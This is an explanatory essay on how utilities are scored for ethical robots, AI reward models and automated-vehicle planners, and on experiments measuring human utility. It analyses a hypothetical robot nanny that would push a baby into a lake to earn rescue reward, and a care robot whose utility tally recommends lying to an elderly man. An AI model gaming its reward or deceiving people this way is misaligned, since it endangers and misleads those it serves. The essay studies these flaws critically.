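In HERA, a software library from the late 2010s, the designer writes every score into a model of the situation. As Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel explain in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, the designer lists the possible actions and their consequences, each of which either happens or doesn't, and writes rules for what causes what. The designer then gives the consequences whole-number utilities. HERA can judge the actions by several ethical principles. Its utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. The paper acknowledges that this principle "presupposes some theory of what is good", which HERA doesn't contain.

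Their first example is the runaway trolley. It will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Each death scores −1 and each death avoided scores +1.

Throw the switch: −1 + 5 = 4

Refrain: 1 − 5 = −4

The utilitarian principle permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. The tally counts every life twice, once for the death and once for the death avoided, so the options differ by 8 instead of 4. The double counting is harmless here because it doubles every difference without changing the order of the options.

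It matters more in another of their examples. A robot looks after Mr Smith, an elderly man who won't exercise. It lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard unless it can motivate him. He believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy. His false belief scores −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

Lie: −1 + 5 = 4

Don't lie: −5

So the robot should lie. If a false belief scores −x, lying totals 5 − x and not lying still totals −5. These are equal at x = 10, so the decision changes only if x is greater than 10, which is twice the value of Mr Smith's health.

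The designer has scored health twice and truth once. Being unhealthy scores −5 for Mr Smith, while having no false belief scores 0. In the trolley case, every bad thing avoided earned a positive score. If the designer treated the false belief in the same way, not lying would score x − 5, and the verdict would change when x passes 5. A false belief that scores −7 therefore makes the lie permissible in one tally and forbidden in the other, even though nobody's view about honesty or health has changed.

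It isn't obvious that a false belief should have its own score. A hedonist would count only how the belief makes Mr Smith feel, and he may feel fine. The authors follow the consequentialists who think lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad. They mention that the −1 could instead be attached to the act of lying, which would leave the total the same.

HERA can also judge the lie by the principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to it. This forbids the lie even at −1, because the false belief is how the robot gets Mr Smith to exercise. HERA's Pareto principle permits an option unless another one is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better for health and worse for truth, so this principle permits both lying and not lying, which gives the robot little guidance. Both principles depend mostly on whether each consequence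 is good or bad and much less on how good or bad it is, though double effect does require the good to outweigh the bad overall. This makes it easier to supply the numbers they need.

Lindner and colleagues also want robots to learn what people value. In their example, a robot doesn't know whether it would be good to bake a cake or to kill three people. It starts by giving a 25% probability to each of the four combinations of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking rises from 50% to 80%. The robot learns which things are good, but the designer decided beforehand how much they matter, with three deaths counting three times as much as a cake.

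The paper also lists as a limitation that its models do not contain agents explicitly. The five people on the track appear only as a −5. For the care home, a designer could write down "Ana has company" and "Ben has company" as two good consequences, and HERA would add up their scores without recording that the two goods belong to different people. It therefore couldn't apply a principle on which Ben's loss matters less if something else makes up for it.

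### Learning from rankings

Most people find it hard to rate how pleasant something is on a numerical scale but easy to say which of two things is more pleasant. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues relied on this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) when they built ETHICS, a dataset that tests how well language models predict common moral judgments. Its section on utilitarianism has about 23,000 pairs of examples. Paid workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, somebody bites into either an apple that turns out to be sour or a capsule of laundry detergent. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those that caused substantial disagreement.

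The researchers then trained language models to give every scenario s a number U(s). For a pair in which people ranked s₁ above s₂, the training procedure tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the model scores both scenarios equally, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the model scores the sour apple 2 units above the detergent, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores the detergent 2 units above the apple. Training therefore raises the preferred scenario's score and lowers the other's. Developers have since fitted reward models, which score an AI system's outputs, to many people's judgments in much the same way.

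The workers never said how much worse the detergent was. The size of the gap comes from the formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, and from whatever the model has learned about similar scenarios. The researchers tested only whether the model ordered pairs correctly. Their best model did so 82% of the time on the ordinary test and 67% on a harder one, compared with 50% for guessing. These were language models from 2020, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the test still has the same limit. Any other set of numbers in the same order would get the same score, including numbers with gaps that would lead a robot to take absurd risks.

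Some of the learned numbers were odd even as a ranking. One model gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and −1.7 to a cup that is half empty. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at only 11.5. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident. The researchers describe this as insensitivity to scope, and the training task may be partly to blame. Workers judged how pleasant a situation was for one person, so nothing in the task taught the model to count people. (It did prefer pulling the lever in a trolley problem, at −4.6 against −7.9.)

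The one person was also hypothetical, because the researchers told workers to rank the scenarios as a typical person from the United States would. That is a sensible way to get agreement about detergent, but it is less useful for Ana and Ben, whose afternoons are worth comparing precisely because they like different things.

### The cost of a collision

Planners for automated vehicles score harm instead of pleasure, for several people at once. A planner generates paths the car could follow over the next few seconds and predicts where the other road users might be. For each of these road users, it combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, usually by multiplying them to get the expected severity.

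Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely, with a 1% chance of hitting him, or stay behind him, with a 2% chance that a van bumps it from the rear. A collision with the cyclist has severity 50 for him and 2 for the car's passengers. A bump has severity 5 for the passengers and 5 for the van's driver. (All these figures are invented.)

Overtake: 0.01 × 50 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.52

Stay behind: 0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.20

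A car that minimises total expected harm stays behind the cyclist, while a car that counts only its own passengers overtakes, because their expected harm is 0.02 if it overtakes and 0.10 if it stays behind. If the designer had scored the cyclist's injuries at 10 instead of 50, the total for overtaking would be 0.12, and the first car would overtake too. She could use crash records to estimate how often a cyclist breaks a leg at a given speed, but not to work out how many sore necks are as bad as a broken leg.

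Much of the recent work starts from the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022). According to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the planner scores each path by its total risk, how well it protects whoever is worst off, how equally it treats people, who is responsible for the risk, and whether anyone's personal risk exceeds a bound. Regional guidelines determine the weights. These criteria can conflict. If one path gives two people risks of 4 and 1 and another gives them 3 and 3, the first has the lower total and the second is better for the worst-off person. The choice between them depends on the weights, so whoever writes the guidelines has taken a position on whether utilitarianism is true. A follow-up, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), keeps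 a risk value for each road user and works on predicting their paths better.

Li and Okhrin use the harm as a limit. Their car learns by reinforcement, collecting reward for ordinary driving goals such as efficiency, while a separate ethical cost tracks the probability and severity of harm to everyone on the road. The learning problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where π is the car's way of driving, J is its expected reward, D is its expected ethical cost and η is the most cost the designer will accept. During training, the program penalises ethical cost more heavily when it exceeds η and less heavily when it doesn't. The designer therefore never states how many seconds of delay are worth a given risk to a pedestrian. She states how much risk is tolerable, and the training finds a rate of exchange that keeps within it. That may be an easier question to put to a regulator, though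 it is no less a moral one. The authors report that the car reduced ethical risk more than other methods did on recorded traffic. Since this is the quantity they trained it to limit, the result is evidence about the training method and not about whether the cost measures the right thing.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that earlier planners estimate risk only from the car's point of view. A collision may be much worse for the other party, who may also know less about what is going to happen. If the car overtakes a driver through his blind spot, he has reason to feel unsafe even if the car's sensors show plenty of room. Their planner therefore makes two risk estimates for the car and each other road user, one from the car's point of view and one from the other road user's. An egoistic cost uses only the first, an altruistic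 cost uses only the second, and a collective cost averages the two. These are very nearly Gips's egoist, altruist and utilitarian, since the collective cost counts a unit of risk equally whoever bears it.

The researchers compared the three costs in 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic cost led to the highest total risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car. The collective cost predictably did well on total risk, which is what that car minimises. The modest increase in the car's own risk is more interesting, but it may not carry over to real roads, because the simulated vehicles didn't react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain their drivers were about its next move.

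That uncertainty also makes the score harder to interpret. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its motion well and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. This is considerate, but a driver who can't predict the car isn't necessarily more likely to get hurt, so the score partly measures how much reason he has to be alarmed. A hedonist would count his alarm as bad in itself, while a designer who cares only about injuries would want to remove it from the score.

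### Rewards for rescue

All these scores are given to outcomes, and most ignore how the outcome came about. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) shows how this can go wrong with a robot nanny beside a lake. A baby in the water scores only −0.2, because it may not drown. A rescued baby scores +0.5. If the robot leaves a dry baby alone, it gets 0, but if it pushes the baby in and rescues it, it gets −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. A robot that is confident it can rescue the baby will therefore do this repeatedly. Russell and Norvig's cleaning agent, which brings in dirt so that it can clean it up, has the same fault.

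The paper proposes scoring the whole sequence of events instead of each state. Averaging the scores isn't enough, because it doesn't penalize the robot for putting someone in danger. A robot that rescues a baby it finds in the water averages 0.15, whether or not it then pushes the baby back in and rescues it again. Two other functions take the robot's responsibility into account. Under both, the first rescue scores 0. Pushing the baby back and rescuing it again lowers the score to −0.1 under one function and −0.05 under the other, and going home while the baby is still in the water scores −0.15 under both. The paper concludes that responsibility is difficult to capture with the standard kind of utility function.

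A utilitarian could reply that the standard kind is fine and that the designer has filled it in badly. If the score measured how the baby is doing, a baby who had stayed dry would score at least as high as one just pulled from the lake, so pushing the baby in to rescue it couldn't raise the score. The mistake was to reward rescues, which are good only because of what they prevent. Likewise, a care robot that scores points for cheering Ben up has a reason to upset him first. Scoring his mood throughout the day would remove that reason.

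This reply works for the nanny, but it won't satisfy everyone when it is applied to cars. A planner that adds up expected harm gives the same score to a collision the car causes and an equally bad one that a reckless driver causes by swerving into it. Utilitarians think it should. People who think the reckless driver should bear more of the risk need a term for responsibility, as in the planner by Geisslinger and co-authors, and someone then has to choose a number for that term too.

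## What do choices between gambles tell us about utility?

Cloos could rank a high fever below perfect health, but he had to invent a number for how much worse it was. A person's choices between gambles can provide such numbers, because they show how much risk the person will accept to get something better. If Ana would give up a sure half-hour with the robot only for a very good chance of a whole hour, the half-hour seems to be worth nearly as much to her as the hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and then to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.

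This inference works only if Ana judges gambles by their expected utility, and it isn't obvious that she does, or should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this doubt by proving that anyone whose preferences obey a few simple axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be gambles or sure outcomes. L ≽ M means that a person likes L at least as much as M, and L ∼ M means that she is indifferent between them. The gamble pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise.

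The first axiom, completeness, requires that she can compare any two gambles:

L ≽ M or M ≽ L

This rules out preferential gaps, like that of the woman who can't rank political freedom against material security. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a judgment about every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill her gaps without breaking the other axioms. But if she could fill them in several ways, several sets of utilities may fit her preferences equally well.

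Transitivity requires her preferences to line up:

if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N

Transitivity rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Larry Temkin and others are not convinced by the money pump argument for it. They argue that different features can matter in different comparisons, so a buyer choosing among three cars might compare one pair by speed, another by safety and the third by beauty, and end up with circular preferences. Broome replies that once we have described a car fully, its desirability can't depend on which car it is compared with.

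Continuity says that a middling option always has a matching gamble on a better and a worse one:

if L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p between 0 and 1

The continuity axiom rules out putting privacy before any amount of comfort, and it rules out treating an outcome as so bad that even a tiny chance of it is never worth taking. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

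The last axiom is independence. For any N, and any p above 0,

L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

Under the independence condition, a result that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the home tosses a coin, and on tails there will be a film instead of a visit. If Ana prefers an hour's visit to half an hour, she should also prefer "an hour on heads, the film on tails" to "half an hour on heads, the film on tails". The usual defence is that only one of the results will happen. Someone's choice of wine can depend on the dish because they have the two together, but Ana will have either the visit or the film, not both. According to Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, this condition was not on von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list and emerged gradually in the years after the war.

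### From axioms to numbers

The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(oᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome oᵢ. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a proof in a form that a computer can check. A more informal proof in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes it easier to see where the numbers come from:

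1. Give the person's best outcome the number 1 and her worst outcome the number 0.
2. By continuity, every other outcome oᵢ has a matching gamble, which gives her the best outcome with some probability uᵢ and the worst outcome otherwise. Let that probability be the utility of oᵢ.
3. By independence, replacing each outcome in a larger gamble with its matching gamble leaves her liking the larger gamble exactly as much as before.
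4. Only the best and worst outcomes now remain, and the total chance of the best one is Σ pᵢuᵢ. She prefers a larger chance of it to a smaller one, so she ranks gambles by this sum.

On this construction, a utility is a probability that the person would accept, and she likes a gamble just as much as a chance of the best outcome equal to the gamble's expected utility. The last step also assumes that she doesn't care whether a chance comes in one stage or two. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries and notes that nearly all early followers of the theory built it into their mathematics, where it is easy to overlook.

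Nothing in the proof depends on using 1 and 0. Replacing every u by au + b, with a positive, changes no choice:

Σ pᵢ(auᵢ + b) = a Σ pᵢuᵢ + b, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Since a > 0, whichever gamble had the larger expected utility before still has the larger one.

The theorem also shows that these are the only changes to the outcomes' numbers that preserve every choice. The numbers therefore form an interval scale, which the robot at the stairs needed.

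### Ana's half-hour and Ben's

A question that finds someone's matching gamble is called a standard gamble. Suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer to have the robot to themselves. A member of staff offers Ana option C, the split hour, or a draw that leads to option A with probability p and to option B otherwise. At 90% she takes the draw, and at 30% she takes the split hour. After more questions, it turns out that she is indifferent at 60%. Ben gets the same offer with A and B exchanged, and he is indifferent at 70%. (These figures are invented.)

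Ana: u(C) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Ben: u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

| | Option A (Ana's hour) | Option C (split) | Option B (Ben's hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

We can use Ana's numbers to predict choices that nobody has asked her about. A draw with a 20% chance of A, a 50% chance of C and a 30% chance of B has an expected utility for her of 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. The split hour has a utility of 0.6, so she should choose it over the draw. Squaring her numbers would make such predictions unreliable, as it did for the robot at the stairs. The split hour would score 0.36, so we would predict that she would give it up for a 50% chance of A, but she wants at least a 60% chance.

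Only two of the six numbers in the table are measurements. The member of staff chose the zeros and ones before asking any questions. A whole hour may be the high point of Ana's month and a mild diversion for Ben, and both would still get a 1. The two measured numbers show where half an hour falls between each person's own worst and best outcomes. For Ana, the step from no visit to half an hour is one and a half times as large as the step from half an hour to an hour (0.6 against 0.4). For Ben, it is two and a third times as large (0.7 against 0.3).

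These answers also assume that Ana and Ben believe the stated probabilities. If Ana suspects that the draw favours Ben, she will ask for more than 60% for that reason alone. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that, even without stated probabilities, a person's preferences can reveal both her utilities and how likely she thinks each event is.

### Attitudes to risk

These steps need not match amounts of well-being, or even how strongly Ana prefers one outcome to another, because they can also depend on how she feels about taking risks. Suppose two other residents, Edith and Frank, both enjoy every minute of the robot's company as much as the minute before, so for each of them half an hour is exactly halfway between nothing and an hour. Edith doesn't mind a gamble and is indifferent between a sure half-hour and a 50% chance of the hour. Frank hates leaving his afternoon to chance,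 and won't give up a sure half-hour for less than an 80% chance of the hour. The standard gamble therefore gives the half-hour a utility of 0.5 for Edith and 0.8 for Frank, although they value it equally.

People can also make the same choices between gambles but value the outcomes differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory explains both choices by giving the second cup less utility than the first. Similarly, Ana's 0.6 may mean that her second half-hour adds less to her afternoon than her first, or that both add the same and she is a little cautious, or some of each.

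This matters to a utilitarian robot because it is supposed to produce well-being. If it treated Frank's 0.8 as an amount of well-being, it would conclude that half an hour does him more good, relative to a whole hour, than it does Edith, when he is only more cautious. Frank's dread of the draw is bad for him and belongs in the calculation, but as a harm done by the draw. A sure half-hour involves no draw, so his dread can't make it any better.

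Maurice Allais, a French economist, thought that strength of preference was real and that one had to ask about it separately. In a 1952 questionnaire, he asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for 150 million over 10 million. The question involves no gamble, so caution can't affect the answer. He held that a formula for expected utility made sense only if its utilities measured this strength. Mongin recounts that many of Allais's opponents said expected utility didn't measure strength of preference. For them, Ana's 0.6 only summarises her choices between gambles. This position is consistent, and probably the safest for an economist who wants to predict what Ana will choose, but a designer who adopts it can't call 0.6 an amount of her good.

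Even the claim that differences in utility carry information relies on a convention. Suppose we compute the expected utility of each of Ana's gambles and then square the result. The split hour scores 0.36 and a 50% chance of A scores 0.25, and all her gambles stay in the same order because we square after averaging. Her preferences therefore fit both sets of scores. We prefer the original scores because we want a gamble's score to be the average of its outcomes' scores. The economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism depends on whether that is a good enough reason to treat the gaps between the original scores as amounts of something. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines two attempts to show that it is. He finds the one by Broome and Mathias Risse uncompelling as a matter of what we ought to accept, and he shows that the other, by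 Broome alone, uses facts about strength of preference in addition to the axioms.

### The Allais paradox

Allais, who doubted that gambles measure strength of preference, also doubted that sensible people obey the axioms. Imagine a draw with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs, and 100 million francs was then worth about $285,000.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
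|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Someone first chooses between Safe 1 and Risky 1, and then, separately, between Safe 2 and Risky 2. Many people choose Safe 1, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and then choose Risky 2, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel much the same and 500 million is a lot more than 100 million. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring Safe 1 means that

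u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring Risky 2 means that

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) < 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0), so 0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the utilities are. The table shows how the choices conflict with independence. In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect the decision. Without the column for those tickets, Safe 1 is identical to Safe 2, and Risky 1 is identical to Risky 2.

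The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry probably overstates how common these choices are when it attributes them to most people. In Allais's own poll of about a hundred people, 46% violated expected utility on this question. Five studies from 1968 to 1979 found rates from 27% to 61%, mostly below 42%. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. The pattern was more likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when the experimenters described each gamble as a list of probabilities instead of in stages.

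One reply to Allais is that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Savage and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa both defended expected utility against him, and the table is a good argument for their side, because its last column gives no reason to prefer one gamble to the other. Another point in their favour is that the pattern is less common when experimenters describe the gambles in stages, which can make the shared part easier to see. But people who were merely confused should err in both directions, and Mongin points out that nearly all the violations go the same way. This could be due to a shared bias or a shared reason.

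Allais thought they had one. Mongin argues that Allais meant the paradox as an objection to the theory of how a rational person should choose, and that later economists misread it as a claim about how people actually behave. In the first choice, someone who gives up the sure fortune to gamble gets nothing if ticket 1 is drawn. In the second, most tickets pay nothing whichever gamble she takes. A prudent person may care about that difference. If so, independence isn't a requirement of rationality, because the value of what she gets on one ticket can depend on what the other tickets would have given her.

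Some defenders of the independence axiom accept Allais's reason and try to fit it into the theory. They say that drawing ticket 1 after choosing Risky 1 leaves a person with nothing and with the regret of having turned down a certain fortune, which is worse than just having nothing. The outcomes in the two choices then differ, so the choices don't violate independence. But if we may redescribe an outcome whenever somebody's choices break an axiom, no choices will ever break one, and the axioms have no content.

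The philosopher Lara Buchak gives up independence instead. In her theory, a gamble is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus something for each possible improvement. An expected utility maximiser multiplies each improvement by the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak lets people multiply it by r(p), where the function r reflects how much they care about what happens in the better cases. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². Suppose that nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

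Safe 1: 1

Risky 1: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ 0.99

Safe 2: 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012

Risky 2: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This person chooses Safe 1 and Risky 2, as Allais thought a prudent person would.

The most widely discussed objection to such theories is that they make people inconsistent over time. Suppose the organiser lets her wait and, before she has to decide, tells her that her ticket is between 1 and 11. In either problem she now faces the same choice, between a sure 100 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. If she takes the sure money, she abandons her plan to take Risky 2, and if she gambles, she abandons her plan to take Safe 1. She could avoid this by sticking to her plans, but then she will sometimes have to act against what she now prefers, or wish that nobody had told her about the ticket. These are real drawbacks, but whether it is irrational to accept them remains in dispute.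 A care robot shouldn't settle the question by treating every cautious resident as confused.

The dispute also affects Ana's and Ben's numbers. If both weighted a chance of p as p², the same answers would give the half-hour a utility of 0.36 for Ana and 0.49 for Ben, instead of 0.6 and 0.7. The standard gamble is especially sensitive to how people weigh chances because it compares a certain outcome with an uncertain one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained the Allais paradox by a tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes, and the half-hour is the certain outcome in both residents' questions.

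The staff can test for this with a second question, offering Ana a 50% chance of C, otherwise B, against some chance of A, otherwise B. If C is worth 0.6, she should be indifferent when the chance of A is 30%, half her earlier answer. Allais predicted that people would often break this pattern too, and would take more risk for the better prize once neither option was certain. This is called the common-ratio effect. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that it, too, depends on how experimenters design the test. If Ana shows the effect, she may accept a 25% chance of A, which implies that C is worth only 0.5 to her. The staff would then have two utilities for the same half-hour, and couldn't tell from her choices which one to give the robot.

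## Can sums of money measure a person's utility?

Instead of using gambles, the staff could ask Ana what she would pay. Suppose she would give up $6 for an hour with the robot and $4 for half an hour. If every dollar mattered equally to her, the half-hour would be worth two-thirds as much to her as the hour.

### A dollar is worth less to someone who has more

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli denied this in 1738. One of his problems was to explain why nobody will pay much for a certain game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Her average winnings are

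½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no limit, but few people would give even $50 to play. Bernoulli's answer was that the benefit of a little extra money is inversely proportional to what a person already has. Adding up many such small benefits gives a logarithm:

u(w) = ln w, where w is her total wealth

By this formula, the game has an expected utility of ln 4 for a player with no other money, so it is worth only $4 to her.

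If Ana has $1,000 saved, another $1,000 adds ln 2,000 − ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69 to her utility. If she has $10,000, the same sum adds ln 11,000 − ln 10,000 ≈ 0.095, about a seventh as much. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of money, and it also makes her cautious. If she has $10,000, a coin toss to win or lose $5,000 has the same expected utility for her as having $8,660 for certain, so she should refuse it.

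The logarithm is one guess at the curve's shape. Gabriel Cramer, another mathematician of the period, proposed the square root. On his curve, the second $1,000 in the example would be worth more than a third as much as the first, instead of a seventh. Choosing between such curves requires measurement. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, judged that attempts to measure utility from household budgets, demand curves and prices had failed, and proposed observing how people choose between risks.

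### Poker dice at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee (1951) tried this with real money in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Each man got a dollar to play with at the start of a session. The experimenters showed him a poker hand and told him the odds of beating it by rolling five dice. He could refuse the bet, or accept it and either win a stated sum or lose five cents. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the experimenters repeated their offers over several weeks and counted a man as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

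They gave refusing a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. When a man is indifferent,

0 = P(lose) × (−1) + P(win) × u(prize), so u(prize) = P(lose) / P(win)

One hand gave him a one-in-six chance of winning, so the prize at which he accepted the bet half the time had a utility of 5. If that prize was 30 cents (an invented figure), then 30 cents had a utility of 5 for him. A man who cared only about his average winnings would have been indifferent at 25 cents. Seven hands gave seven points on each man's utility curve, with utilities from 0.5 to 101.

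One undergraduate chose too erratically to have a curve. The other students' curves tended to flatten as the prizes grew, as Bernoulli would have expected, but the Guardsmen's tended to get steeper. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict how the men would respond to more complicated bets, with two hands and two prizes. They admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", though the general direction was right.

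The curves can't show whether a dollar meant more to the Guardsmen than to the Harvard men. Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson in 1950 that it did, because Guardsmen would play against bad odds once the prize got interesting. But the experimenters assigned losing five cents a utility of −1 for every man. If all the wins and losses had mattered ten times as much to the Guardsmen, they would have made the same choices and had the same curves. Their choices show only that large prizes, relative to small ones, appealed more to them than to the students.

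### Nonsense dice at Stanford

In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) found three faults with the design of Mosteller and Nogee's Harvard experiment. Mosteller and Nogee hadn't systematically tested whether their numbers formed an interval scale. Nearly all their questions offered a choice between gambling and not gambling, so a man who enjoyed gambling for its own sake would seem to value the prizes more than he did. They also assumed that each man believed the odds he was told.

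The Stanford team tested nineteen male students who had signed up for stapling or yard work at a dollar an hour. When each student arrived, the experimenters offered him the chance to gamble with his two dollars' wages instead, and warned him that if he lost everything he would have to do the original job for nothing. Only one declined. The team first had to find an event that the students thought was as likely to happen as not. Most of them favoured one side of a coin, but a die with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three finally worked.

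The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1, and then looked for four more sums, spaced evenly in utility. To find the loss with a utility of −3, they offered a choice between losing 4 cents for certain and rolling the die to win 6 cents or lose some larger sum. Both sides of the die are equally likely, so a student who is indifferent must have

½ × 1 + ½ × u(larger loss) = −1, so u(larger loss) = −3

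They found the other three sums from choices between two gambles, in which a taste for gambling should cancel out. One student's results looked like this:

| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents, if only average winnings mattered | −24 | −14 | −4 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Cents, for this student | −18 to −15 | −11 to −10 | −4 | 6 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 18 |

The experimenters then tested the scale on combinations they hadn't used to find the sums. If the spacing is right, for example, the student should be indifferent between a roll for the outcomes at 1 and −5 and a roll for those at −1 and −3, because both pairs add up to −4. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed every check. Of the four who failed, two hadn't really wanted to gamble and two were tense and asked for advice.

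The students' ranges were also fairly stable. Eight students came back after a few days or weeks, two of them twice, which allowed 48 comparisons between old and new ranges. The ranges overlapped in 42 cases, including 23 in which they were identical. Four of the six that didn't overlap came from one foreign student who had some difficulty with the language.

This is good evidence that some people's choices between small bets fit an interval scale, but it is a little weaker than fifteen out of nineteen suggests. For a third of the students, the check failed and the experimenters, supposing that a taste for gambling was the cause, moved the first loss by a cent and measured the later sums again. Some ranges were also wide enough to pass easily. One student's sum for −5 could have been anywhere between a loss of 18 cents and a loss of 7 cents.

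Bernoulli's curve fit the results badly. None of the fifteen people was consistently cautious or consistently reckless over the whole range. Most would accept poor odds for a small win but pay to avoid a small loss. Only a third of the ranges included the sum that someone who cared only about average winnings would have given.

Davidson and colleagues warned that their method needs outcomes that come in small steps, as money does. Moscati recounts that when Davidson and Suppes tried to measure seven music students' utilities for classical records, many of the choices went round in circles. (The robot's visits come in minutes, so the staff might do better with Ana than the philosophers did with records.)

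### Naming a price

Both experiments took dozens of questions to find each person's points of indifference. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that needs one answer per gamble. The experimenter gives someone a gamble and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. He then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the gamble at that price. Otherwise, she keeps the gamble and plays it.

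She does best by answering honestly. Suppose a gamble is worth 40 cents to her. If she says 50 and the draw is 45, she keeps the gamble when she would rather have sold it. If she says 30 and the draw is 35, she sells it for less than it is worth to her. Naming 40 avoids both mistakes, and she gains nothing by bargaining because her answer never changes the price she gets.

The experimenter then assigns $1 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. If she sells a 50% chance of $1 for 40 cents, then 40 cents has a utility of 0.5. If she sells a 50% chance of 40 cents for 15 cents, then 15 cents has a utility of 0.25, and the experimenter can continue in this way. An error in the first answer carries over into all the later ones, as it did at Stanford.

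People often don't respond to the procedure as intended. The prices they state shift with the range from which the experimenter draws, though the range shouldn't matter. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people misunderstand the game. If they do, practice might fix the problem. There is also a theoretical difficulty, because the random draw turns a person's answer into a gamble on a gamble. The argument for answering honestly then relies on independence, the axiom that Allais's cautious subjects seem to reject.

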